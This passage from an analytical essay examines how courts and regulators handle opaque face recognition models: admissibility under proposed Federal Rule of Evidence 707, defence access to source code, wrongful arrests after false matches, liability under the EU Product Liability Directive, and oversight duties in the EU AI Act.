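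The six conditions can't guarantee that the tests will cover whatever goes wrong next. A shortcut might work on every image the laboratory has and fail on images from the next generation of cameras. Konrad and colleagues accept that evidence about a model's internal workings is necessary where nothing else gives a reliable signal, though they have deceptive AI systems in mind, not cameras. If such a shortcut is a serious possibility, then by their own reasoning the police would need at least a partial understanding of the network.

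## Must a vision model be explainable for its output to be used at trial?

American evidence law doesn't require a prosecutor to explain how a machine works before the jury hears its output. Judges ask whether the method is reliable, and test results can establish that without explaining how the network works. But a federal committee of judges and lawyers has spent three years on rules for AI evidence, and under its drafts, output from a machine that nobody can explain would start at a disadvantage.

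Suppose the shop thief case goes to trial in the United States, and the prosecutor wants to tell the jury that face recognition software matched the defendant to the still. Which rules apply depends on who presents the match.

### If an expert presents the match

Expert witnesses must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The prosecutor must show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods behind it are reliable, and the expert has reliably applied them to the facts of the case. The words "more likely than not" were added in 2023. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), written by the federal judge who chairs the committee, explains that many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury when the judge should have settled them first.

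Judges assess reliability using the five factors that the Supreme Court suggested in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The table applies these factors to a face match.

| *Daubert* factor | What a judge could examine |
|---|---|
| Testing | Whether anyone has tested this version of the software on images like the still |
| Error rate | How often it returns innocent people at the threshold and gallery size that the police used |
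| Peer review | Published research on the method, though the vendor's own network is usually secret |
| Standards | Rules on the quality and editing of probes, and on who reviews the results |
| General acceptance | Whether experts accept matches as proof of identity and not only as leads |

None of these factors is about explanation. The Court meant the list to be flexible, so a judge may consider explanation but is not required to exclude a well-tested method just because its workings are obscure.

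The same problem arises with human fingerprint examiners, who can't fully explain how they decide that two prints match. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by President Obama's science advisers, recommends "black-box" studies, in which researchers give many examiners prints from known sources and count the mistakes. According to the report, only such studies can establish that a subjective method is valid. A judge who accepts these studies of examiners can hardly reject similar studies of software just because they don't explain how the software works.

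Choosing the right error rate is harder. The National Physical Laboratory found that, at some thresholds, the UK's police software returned innocent people far more often in searches for Black women than in searches for white men. If the defendant is a Black woman, an expert who relied on the overall error rate would not have reliably applied the method to the facts of the case.

A lack of explanation can also matter under that requirement. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if only the expert's word connects it to the data. Expert testimony that the defendant is the thief because the software gave a score of 0.95 has this flaw. A likelihood ratio calibrated on similar stills would provide the missing connection. An account of what the network compared might also help, but nobody can yet give a complete one.

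State courts have their own rules. Some, including New York's, still use the older test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which depends on whether the relevant experts generally accept the method.

### If the witness only pressed the button

Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply to a detective who uploads a still, prints the result and tells the jury about it. Furman illustrates this gap with face recognition, where the witness merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Under Rule 902(13), the prosecutor might not need a witness, because a certificate can establish that the printout is authentic. But an authentic printout can still be wrong, and the usual test for authenticity is only whether a jury could reasonably find that the item is what the prosecutor says it is.

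Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks American evidence rules can mostly cope with AI but agrees that they have a gap. According to his abstract, reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. Judging by its title, Bellin's paper offers a "hearsay solution", a reference to the rule that restricts second-hand statements. The committee considers hearsay law a poor fit because it protects defendants by letting them cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine software.

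The committee proposed a new Rule 707 instead. Under the version published in August 2025, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to satisfy Rule 702 whenever the same conclusion from a human witness would. The proposal exempted only the output of "simple scientific instruments". The software's output would then have to pass the reliability test even if the detective presenting it knew nothing about the software.

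### When nobody can explain the result

The published text of Rule 707 didn't mention explanation. The committee addressed it in the accompanying note, which guides judges but isn't part of the rule. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025) gives the wording that the committee tentatively approved that November. According to the note, sometimes nobody can explain how a system reached a result, because "the machine has developed the ability to program itself". In most such cases, the judge should find that the side offering the evidence hasn't shown that the method is reliable. But that side can overcome the problem by showing how the machine was trained and establishing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low.

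The committee therefore adopted a presumption against unexplained machines, which good testing can rebut. The compromise is sensible, but its wording has some problems.

First, it treats inexplicability as something that happens "sometimes". Every deep face network is inexplicable in this sense because of how its developers trained it, not because it learned to program itself. The presumption would therefore apply in every face recognition case, and the outcome would depend entirely on the validation studies.

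Presuming that a system is unreliable only when nobody can explain it could reward bad explanations, because it gives the prosecutor a reason to claim that somebody can. A vendor could produce a heat map that highlights the eyes and jaw, and few judges would know how little some heat maps reveal about the network. It would be safer to require validation whether or not anyone offers an explanation.

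The note also does not define a "low" error rate. If the gallery is large, most reported matches can be wrong even at a false match rate of one in a million. The judge needs an error rate for the whole search, and preferably for the human review as well.

The committee compares an unexplained machine with an expert who relies on experience. Since 2000, the note to Rule 702 has called for such an expert to explain how that experience leads to the conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis. Training on millions of faces is something like experience, but a network is much easier to test than a human witness.

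By May 2026 the committee had made its draft stricter. The prosecutor would now have to use an expert to show how the machine was trained and how rarely it errs. In 2025 the committee had expected the reliability standards to be difficult, and sometimes impossible, to meet without expert testimony. In the revised note they "will ordinarily be impossible to meet" without it, though convincing validation tests and objective studies might occasionally be enough. The suggested jury instruction still warns jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it, but the committee removed the 2025 warning against assuming that it is unreliable for that reason.

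The text of Rule 707(b) also changed, and the revised version ordinarily requires the side offering AI evidence to provide an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence". Read strictly, this requires an account of the mechanism, which no expert could give for a face match. On a looser reading, the expert only has to explain why the output deserves trust by describing how the model was trained and tested. The note supports the looser reading, because it allows validation to make up for the lack of an explanation. But the note has less authority than the text, so a judge who preferred the strict reading could exclude the output of any deep vision model unless the circumstances were exceptional.

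The note also lists what judges would usually consider. They would ask whether the training data represent the population involved in the case and whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances. They would also consider what records it keeps, whether anyone can reproduce its output, whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether the other side has access to it, for instance through a research licence. These checks are all possible with an opaque network. The note's last item is whether the opponent has received enough information about "how and why the process works". For a face network, much of the "how" is available but little of the "why".

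Judged by this list, the shop thief match would probably fail for reasons that have little to do with interpretability. The National Physical Laboratory's tests used much better images than the blurred still, so the circumstances aren't sufficiently similar. The prosecutor could fix that by commissioning a test on images of similar quality to the still.

### The argument over Rule 707

The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the rule, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The public had until 16 February 2026 to comment. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Of the 59 that arrived by the deadline, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 called for changes and 27 opposed it.

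The Justice Department does not want Rule 707 adopted. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee in May 2026 that courts had not yet seen the problem of parties offering AI evidence without an expert. Judges could already require an expert under Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence. Shapiro also worried that the rule would cover familiar forensic tools that combine AI with other software.

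Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. Owens distinguished between software that copies the contents of a phone, which may need no expert, and an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns or infers who is close to whom. The AI tool's output is an opinion. By the same reasoning, the shop camera's recording is a copy of what happened, while the match is an opinion about who is in it.

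Many commenters, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, agreed with the defenders that the problem already exists. Others feared the rule would make things worse. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) applauds the rule's goals but argues that its text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. The worry is that a rule on how to admit AI output without an expert might encourage parties to leave the expert out.

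Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who advised the committee, rejected this criticism. In a comment letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Roth wrote that "the status quo already allows this". A judge today could admit a program's analysis through an ordinary witness with no Rule 702 scrutiny, so Rule 707 would add a barrier where there is none. Roth seems right about the gap in the rules, but the Justice Department may still be right that prosecutors rarely exploit it, at least for face recognition.

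In testimony included in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) packet, another critic objected that Rule 702 is worded for human experts, so each reader would have to translate its terms for models and algorithms. The committee responded by writing the four requirements into Rule 707 itself. It refused to create separate standards for machines, because courts would then test the same output differently depending on whether an expert presented it.

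The committee considered three revised versions in May 2026. One always required an expert to establish reliability before the judge. Another also required the expert to appear at trial, so that the defence could cross-examine them. Members preferred the compromise already described, under which an expert is ordinarily necessary but other proof can be enough in exceptional cases. They also replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", dropped the exemption for simple instruments and required advance notice to the other side.

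They then unanimously agreed to study the draft further instead of publishing it again. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a meeting in Boston for 15 October 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, the symposium planned for that month was to reconsider whether Rule 707 and a companion rule on deepfakes were necessary.

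The Rule 707 project now looks likely to stall. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" it, amid concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI. The committee that oversees all the federal rules next meets on 5 January 2027. Until somebody revives the rule, its advice on unexplained machines does not bind judges, although a lawyer could still cite it as the view of people who studied the question for years.

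### Face matches as proof of identity

American prosecutors usually treat a face match as a lead and prove identity with other evidence, so courts have rarely had to decide whether a match is reliable enough for a jury. In *People v. Reyes* (2020), a burglary case, a New York trial judge wrote that experts did not agree that matches were reliable enough to serve as identification evidence in court. This was a comment in a pretrial decision, not a ruling after a full hearing on the science.

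The software has improved since then, but that may not be enough to pass a test of general acceptance. Police forces tell investigators that a match is intelligence, not evidence. As long as the main users of the technology say this, a prosecutor will struggle to show that experts accept a match as proof.

One judge has excluded the output of another kind of vision model partly because the model was opaque. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a murder case in Washington State, the defence wanted to show jurors a phone video that an expert had sharpened with AI software. The judge excluded the video under the *Frye* test, finding that forensic video analysts did not generally accept the method and that the software used opaque methods to determine what the picture should show. The defence's expert did not know what videos the developer had used to train the software.

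*Puloka* is a useful but limited precedent for a lawyer who wants to exclude a face match. The software in that case added detail to a picture that jurors might have taken for a recording. A face matcher offers a conclusion about the still without altering it, and the jury can reject that conclusion. The expert in *Puloka* also had neither an explanation nor good validation, so the case doesn't show what the judge would have done with a method that was opaque but well tested.

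English courts have been more permissive with human experts. In *R v Atkins* (2009), the Court of Appeal allowed a facial comparison expert to say how strongly the similarities between two images suggested that they showed the same man. No database recorded how common the features were, so the opinion rested on experience, and the court wanted jurors to understand that. A calibrated face matcher could provide better statistics than this witness had, but the defence could not cross-examine it.

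Ontario, Canada, may soon have written rules on AI evidence for civil cases, though not for criminal trials. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to release the text in November 2026.

### What the defence can obtain

If the jury never hears about the match, Rule 702 gives the defendant little help in attacking it. He may still need to know how the search worked, because it may be why the police investigated him and not somebody else. Vendors often say that the details are trade secrets.

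New Jersey's leading case on this objection, *State v. Pickett* (2021), concerns DNA. The prosecution in a murder case relied on TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Its maker had offered to let the defence inspect the source code, but only on restrictive terms. An appeals court ordered access under a protective order, which lets the defence's experts examine the code but forbids them to reveal it. A judge deciding such a request should consider whether it has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's property, and anything particular to the case.

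The trial judge had not yet decided whether TrueAllele was reliable enough for the jury, and the appeals court wanted the defence to see the code before the hearing on that question. Otherwise the judge would have had to decide mostly on the word of the program's maker and of laboratories that used it. The court also pointed out that people write source code and can make mistakes in it, so a program can be faulty even if the science behind it is sound.

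Other courts have given trade secrets more weight. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court refused to order disclosure of the same program's source code because the defendant had not shown that he needed it. A requirement like this can be impossible to meet. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida man convicted of selling cocaine wanted the photographs of the other people a face search had returned. The appeals court rejected his claim because he couldn't show that any of them looked like the culprit, which he could hardly do without seeing their photographs.

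New Jersey's courts took the opposite view of face searches in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). After an armed robbery at a shop in 2019, detectives sent a still from the surveillance video to a state intelligence centre, which found no match. They then gave the video to the New York Police Department, where an analyst chose a different still, ran a search and named Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses later picked his photograph from sets the police showed them.

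The defence asked for the name and version of the software, its source code and error rates, the original and edited probes, the full list of candidates with their scores, details of the database, and the analyst's report and qualifications. The trial judge refused, but the appeals court reversed that decision, relying partly on *Pickett*. It held that the material bore directly on the reliability of the search and on Arteaga's guilt or innocence. Because the technology was so new, nobody could tell whether the material would help to clear him without seeing it.

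*Arteaga* binds only New Jersey's courts, but its reasoning explains why a match can matter even if the prosecutor keeps it out of the trial. The witnesses saw Arteaga's photograph because the software had returned his name. If the search was careless, the jury may give their identifications less weight, and the other candidates the software returned may include the real robber.

Source code is less useful for a face network than it was in *Pickett*. Programmers wrote the steps TrueAllele uses to weigh DNA evidence, so an expert can read them and find a mistake. A face network's code contains no such steps, because what the network has learned is stored in its weights. Arteaga's lawyers also asked which facial measurements the system used, but a modern network has no list of measurements to disclose.

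Access to a working copy of the software would usually help the defence more. A protective order could let an expert run searches without taking the weights away, which should meet most of a vendor's concerns about secrecy. In Arteaga's case, the obvious experiment was to run the still that had produced no match in New Jersey through New York's system and see whose name came first.

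## Who answers when a vision model is wrong?

In the known cases where US police arrested the wrong person after a face match, prosecutors usually dropped the charges before trial, so courts did not apply the rules of evidence to the match. That left suing as the person's main way to hold someone accountable for the mistake. These lawsuits are mostly about what police did with the match, and much less about how the software produced it.

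### Fifteen known arrests

Yu and Wessler, lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), list 14 people whom US police wrongly arrested between 2019 and 2025 because of false face recognition matches. The ACLU campaigns against police use of face recognition and has sued on behalf of one of the 14, Robert Williams. In July 2026, *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach, First Amended Complaint* (2026) put the number at 15, after the public learned that Jacksonville, Florida, had jailed a man from North Carolina for nearly three months.

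The true number is probably higher, because these cases can take years to surface. The public learned of Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis more than three years after it happened, and of Kimberlee Williams's arrest almost five years after. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the count without knowing how many searches police ran and how many mistakes remain undiscovered.

The errors often began with a poor image. *Williams v. City of Detroit, First Amended Complaint* (2024) describes poorly lit footage of a man whose hat obscured his face. Large galleries also make an innocent look-alike more likely, and Florida's shared police system held more than 38.5 million images in 2022.

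A wrong candidate does no great harm if police then check whether he could have committed the crime. The table shows what police overlooked in four cases, according to Yu and Wessler and the Dillon complaint.

| Person arrested | What should have raised doubts | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks (New Jersey) | Police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results | 10 days |
| Michael Oliver (Detroit) | Tattoos covered his arms | 3 days |
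| Kimberlee Williams (Maryland warrants) | She lived in Oklahoma and had posted on social media from there | 6 months |
| Robert Dillon (Florida) | He lived more than 300 miles from the crime | Overnight |

Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. An officer could notice that without knowing anything about neural networks. The arrests are therefore good evidence for requiring corroboration but weak evidence for requiring interpretability.

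Police did sometimes seek corroboration, but from witnesses who could be misled by the same resemblance as the software. In more than half of the 15 cases, police showed a witness a set of photographs and the witness picked the wrongly matched person. The court in *Arteaga* recognised this danger. The Dillon complaint adds that police fill the rest of the set with people who resemble their suspect, not the culprit, so a look-alike found by the software will usually be the closest match to the culprit in the set.

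Suppose, using invented figures, that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60 per cent of the time. They pick an innocent suspect 40 per cent of the time if a face search produced the suspect, because the search selects people who look like the culprit, but only 10 per cent of the time if police found the suspect another way. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.5 for a suspect from a face search, compared with 6 for a suspect found another way.

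### Only an investigative lead

Most police policies on face recognition contain a rule meant to prevent such arrests. Under the Jacksonville Beach police order quoted in the Dillon complaint, matches are "strictly investigative leads" and the force must act on its "own identity determination".

This rule makes the model's opacity matter much less in law. To arrest someone, American police need probable cause, which means enough facts for a reasonable person to believe the suspect committed the crime. If those facts come from other evidence, nobody has to explain the match.

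*Plausible Cause* (Brennan-Marquez, 2017) offers a reason why a match alone shouldn't be enough, however accurate the software. Brennan-Marquez imagines police who want to search a flat that a machine has picked out, but who can cite only the machine's performance rate. The paper holds that police must be able to explain why the facts they observed suggest wrongdoing, so that a judge can examine the explanation.

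This duty falls on the police, who can meet it with facts from outside the network, so it does not require the network to be interpretable. A detective in the shop thief case could tell the judge that the man's phone was near the shop and that he sold the stolen goods the next day. In *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*, Selbst (2017) replies to Brennan-Marquez that explanations must be tied to a question. The judge's question is whether this man was probably the thief, and a description of the network's features would not answer it.

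Police need to corroborate a system's match because they rarely know how likely it is to be right in the search in front of them, and corroboration is easier than establishing that probability. Someone who trusts testing might object that a match can be better evidence than many informants provide, and that police would need nothing more if they knew 98 per cent of the system's reported matches were right.

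The lead-only rule often fails because it doesn't specify what officers should do with a lead. The Dillon complaint alleges that the Jacksonville Beach order sets no standard for the quality of the probe image and doesn't list the evidence officers should obtain before seeking a warrant. An officer can then make an "identity determination" by glancing at two photographs, which repeats the software's comparison.

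Breaking the rule may also have few consequences for an officer. The Kentucky League of Cities' *Facial Recognition* (2023), a sample policy for the state's police forces, disclaims any higher duty of care in civil claims. The revised sample (Kentucky League of Cities, 2025) limits the consequences of a proven violation to internal discipline or criminal charges. A force can therefore announce a safeguard while denying that the people it protects may rely on it in court.

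A separate model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet allows only algorithms that NIST has evaluated, and requires a minimum accuracy in every demographic group. It leaves the minimum percentage blank for each force to fill in. Even a high minimum wouldn't have protected the people listed in the table if the real culprits weren't in the gallery.

### *Osorio v. Kilmer*

A federal judge in Kentucky has given the lead-only rule some constitutional backing. In 2024, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. Osorio sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the Florence Police Department, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. He alleges that Kilmer relied solely on a face match and did not properly verify the suspect's identity, although under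 department policy, matches were only leads.

ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case in early November 2026. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that a person has committed a crime.

Kilmer denies wrongdoing and claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that the law had already clearly established. Meredith held that immunity does not protect Kilmer at this stage. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Osorio still has to prove his. Kilmer can raise immunity again once both sides have gathered evidence.

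Kilmer's warrant would normally help him, but a warrant doesn't protect an officer who got it by deliberately or recklessly misleading the judge about something important, a principle that goes back to *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). Meredith saw "good reason" to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he came to suspect Osorio.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the quoted words leave open what counts as corroboration. If a witness's choice from a set of photographs is enough, many of the 15 arrests would meet the requirement. But requiring corroboration is the right approach, because an officer who explained the match perfectly and checked nothing else would still have arrested a man who wasn't at the bank.

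### A search that the judge never heard about

*Osorio* and *State v. Tolbert*, a Cleveland murder case, both depend partly on what the detective left out. The ACLU of Ohio, which supports the defendant, sets out the facts in *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025). In February 2024 a camera recorded a fatal shooting, but the footage was too poor to identify the gunman. Days later, police watched footage of a man walking from a nearby apartment building to a shop and thought he looked like the killer.

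An intelligence centre ran the shop footage through Clearview AI, a commercial face search service. The search returned eight photographs, two of which showed Qeyeon Tolbert. Police told the judge that the centre had identified Tolbert. They did not mention face recognition or the photographs of other people. The judge issued a search warrant, and police found a handgun in Tolbert's apartment.

The trial judge excluded the gun and everything else from the search. Prosecutors appealed, arguing that the match was only one part of a larger investigation, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*. In September 2025 the appeals court reversed, because the trial judge hadn't decided whether police made false statements deliberately or recklessly, or whether the rest of the application showed probable cause. In January 2026 the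 trial judge found that police had made such statements and that the rest of the application did not show probable cause, and excluded the evidence again. The prosecutors appealed three days later and filed their brief in March.

The software may well have correctly identified the man who walked to the shop. The officers' belief that he was the gunman was weaker, and no explanation of Clearview's network could have strengthened it. If Tolbert is guilty, the prosecution may lose its best evidence because the search was hidden. Hiding it also kept the judge who signed the warrant from asking about the other faces, which matters if Tolbert is innocent.

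Omissions like this are hard to detect. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes reports that credit an identification to a review of footage and "subsequent investigation", leaving out the AI step. Yu and Wessler say police also concealed the face search from the court in Kimberlee Williams's case. A rule requiring officers to disclose any face search in a warrant application would be easy to follow and would let judges ask for corroboration before an arrest instead of years afterwards.

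### Detroit's new rule and two pending suits

Robert Williams, whom Detroit police held for about 30 hours in 2020, settled his lawsuit in 2024. Under the settlement, Detroit officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up, a weak form of corroboration that the lead-only rule doesn't exclude. Indiana has put a similar protection into state law. The settlement also required Detroit to audit earlier cases in which officers had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.

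This rule would have forced police to look further in at least half of the known cases. It wouldn't have covered Kimberlee Williams's case, because the detectives relied on their own comparison of the photographs. A better version would require evidence that doesn't depend on what the suspect looks like.

Two pending suits test how far responsibility extends beyond the arresting officer. Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, alleges that police arrested him for trying to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, a city he had never visited. His complaint alleges that the detective knew the suspect was supposed to be a regular customer and that a licence plate database showed no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the county around that date. The detective allegedly left such facts out of the warrant application and showed the photographs to a witness who hadn't seen the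 crime.

Dillon is suing the detective, the city, the sheriff of Jacksonville and a sergeant whose office handled face searches for other forces. The original complaint, *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach, Complaint* (2026), also named the sheriff of Pinellas County, whose office runs Florida's shared face database, but the amended complaint does not.

In Reno, Nevada, Jason Killinger is suing over a 2023 arrest that he says followed a false match by a casino's security system. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, reports that the police department's liability depends on how it trained its officers. An American city is liable for its officers' constitutional violations only if the plaintiff shows that a policy, a custom or a serious failure of training caused them. A force that gives its officers a face search but no instructions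 on checking the results therefore creates a liability risk beyond the officers' own.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We usually hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could control it and foresee how it would behave. The maker of an ordinary machine can do both, and an operator who ignores the manual becomes responsible instead. But when a machine learns its own rules from data, neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame either of them, and there is nobody else to blame.

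A face recognition network fits this description fairly well. Its developers didn't choose what the 512 numbers in a template represent, and they couldn't have predicted that it would mistake one particular stranger for another.

But Osorio wants someone to answer for his arrest, not for a high similarity score, and a person decided to arrest him. Kilmer could foresee that the software would sometimes return an innocent person, since his department's policy was written for that possibility, even if he couldn't foresee which one. We hold dog owners responsible on similar grounds. They know that dogs bite and they control the lead, even though they can't predict whom the dog will bite or explain what goes on in its brain.

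A named person or organisation that chooses to use a model can be responsible for the results without understanding how it works. Armed forces have long held commanders responsible in a similar way. The deployer needs to know how often the model fails, in what conditions, and what to do about it. If a police force uses a model without knowing these things, its ignorance is a reason to blame it.

Matthias's worry is more convincing when many people each contribute a little. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator sent a picture to an email list, and someone on it ran a face search and replied with her name. The investigator passed the name to police in three counties, but two of the three forces weren't told that it had come from software. In Florida, according to the Dillon complaint, the training materials for the shared database leave the decision about a match to the end user.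 Anyone in such a chain can say that somebody else was supposed to check. This gap in responsibility comes from how people divided the work, and it would exist even if the network were perfectly transparent.

The case is harder when nobody does anything wrong. Suppose the officer in the shop case finds that the matched man's phone was near the shop and that he had recently sold similar goods. The officer tells the judge everything, gets a warrant and arrests the man, who is innocent but loses his job after a week in a cell. An honest mistake by an eyewitness can cause the same harm. The fair response is probably for the state to compensate the man without proof of fault, because the public benefits from the searches while he suffers the harm.

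### Making the manufacturer carry the burden

Opacity matters more when the injured person sues the company that built the model, which neither Williams nor Dillon did. To win, they would generally have had to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused their arrests. That is difficult when even the vendor can't explain why the model gave two faces a high score.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for harm from a defective product even if they took reasonable care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

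The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose this evidence, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use.

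The directive also helps claimants in cases involving deep networks, whose weights would be of little use to them even after disclosure. If proving the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult, especially because of technical complexity, the claimant needs to show only that it is likely. The court then presumes it, and the manufacturer has to rebut the presumption. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

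This rule is a sensible way to deal with opacity in civil law. It makes the manufacturer bear the risk that the cause of a failure will remain unclear, without banning models that nobody understands or demanding an explanation that may be worthless. Vendors with good test records and logs will find it easier to rebut the presumption, so the rule also rewards validation.

But the directive would do little for someone in Osorio's position. It compensates for death, personal injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Loss of liberty isn't on the list, and under the preamble, privacy violations, discrimination and purely financial losses do not by themselves create liability. A man who spent a week in a cell and lost his job would have no claim for that alone. If the arrest caused a diagnosed depressive illness, he could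 claim for the illness and the resulting losses.

He would then have to show that the software was defective, and a false match may not be enough. The vendor would say that a face search is meant to return look-alikes and that the vendor had told the police to treat them as leads. His case would be stronger if he could show that the software falsely matched people like him far more often than the vendor had stated. The officer's carelessness wouldn't necessarily relieve the vendor of liability, because the directive doesn't let a manufacturer reduce it on the ground that someone else's act also contributed to the damage.

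The directive also applies to manufacturers and others who supply products, so it doesn't make a police force liable just for using one. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, including some against users of AI. That would have been closer to what a wrongly arrested person needs, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Such a person must instead rely on national laws on unlawful detention and state liability.

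Legislatures could apply the same method to arrests. If a police force could not produce the probe image, the candidate list and a record of what its officers checked before the arrest, the court would presume that the officers had not corroborated the match. The force could rebut the presumption with evidence about its investigation, which it should have even if it cannot explain how the network produced the match.

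## What do regulators demand of systems that identify people?

Regulators can set conditions before the police run a search, whereas lawsuits come after the arrest. Some of the most detailed conditions are in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which bans some uses of AI and classes others as high-risk. The Act requires the police to know what a system can and can't do, and to account for their own decisions. Although it tells people to "understand" systems and "interpret" their output, it doesn't require anyone to know how the network works. Most of the duties haven't started yet.

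### Live cameras

Article 5 of the EU AI Act restricts live face recognition by the police. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the restriction covers systems that identify people in publicly accessible places at a distance, more or less instantly and without their active involvement. It doesn't cover passport gates, which only check whether travellers are who they claim to be.

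Police may use such systems to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life. They may also look for suspects in crimes that are on the Act's list and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Ordinary shoplifting isn't on the list, so police couldn't use live cameras to look for a shoplifter. Each country must pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions.

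The police then need permission from a judge or an independent authority for each use, though in an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours. They must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system, and notify two regulators of every use.

These requirements are procedural, and a judge can decide whether a search is necessary and proportionate without knowing what the network computes. The error rate should matter to that decision, but Article 5 sets no maximum. If 50,000 people walk past a camera and the system wrongly flags one in 10,000, it will flag about five innocent people, which is easier to justify in a search for a kidnapped child than in one for a burglar.

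It also doesn't apply to a shop that looks for thieves on its own behalf. The Act treats that use as high-risk, and data protection law restricts it too.

### What the reviewer must understand

Searching recorded images is also high-risk, so it carries more duties. Under Article 13, a system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The deployer here is the police force using the system. The vendor's instructions must state how accurate the system is, what could make it fail and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. They must also cover features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable", so a vendor whose product has no such features can omit this.

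Article 13 of the EU AI Act is mostly a duty to disclose test results. Article 15 requires "appropriate" accuracy but gives no figure. For an officer using the system, the most important part of interpreting the output correctly is learning from the instructions that a score of 0.80 isn't an 80 per cent probability.

The European Commission's *Article 14* comes closest to requiring interpretability. It requires that the people who oversee a system be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of it and interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available. They don't have to understand the system's mechanism. A reviewer who knows how often the software returns innocent people when the probe image is blurred meets the standard better than one who can name a few features in the network. The article doesn't require anyone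 to invent a tool for explaining matches if no reliable one exists.

Overseers must also stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice. That awareness may not help much, since telling people how accurate the system was made no clear difference to their performance in one face-matching experiment described earlier.

For remote identification, Article 14 also bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's preamble, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says this is because a wrong match has serious consequences. It also allows the person operating the system to be one of the two.

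A second reviewer helps less than one might expect. In an earlier example, 32 per cent of reported matches were right, and a reviewer accepted 90 per cent of right matches and 60 per cent of wrong ones. If two such reviewers both accept a match, the odds that it is right are

$$0.475\times\frac{0.90}{0.60}\times\frac{0.90}{0.60}\approx 1.07$$

That is a 52 per cent chance, compared with 42 per cent after one reviewer. Even this assumes the two reviewers make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely when both see the same look-alike.

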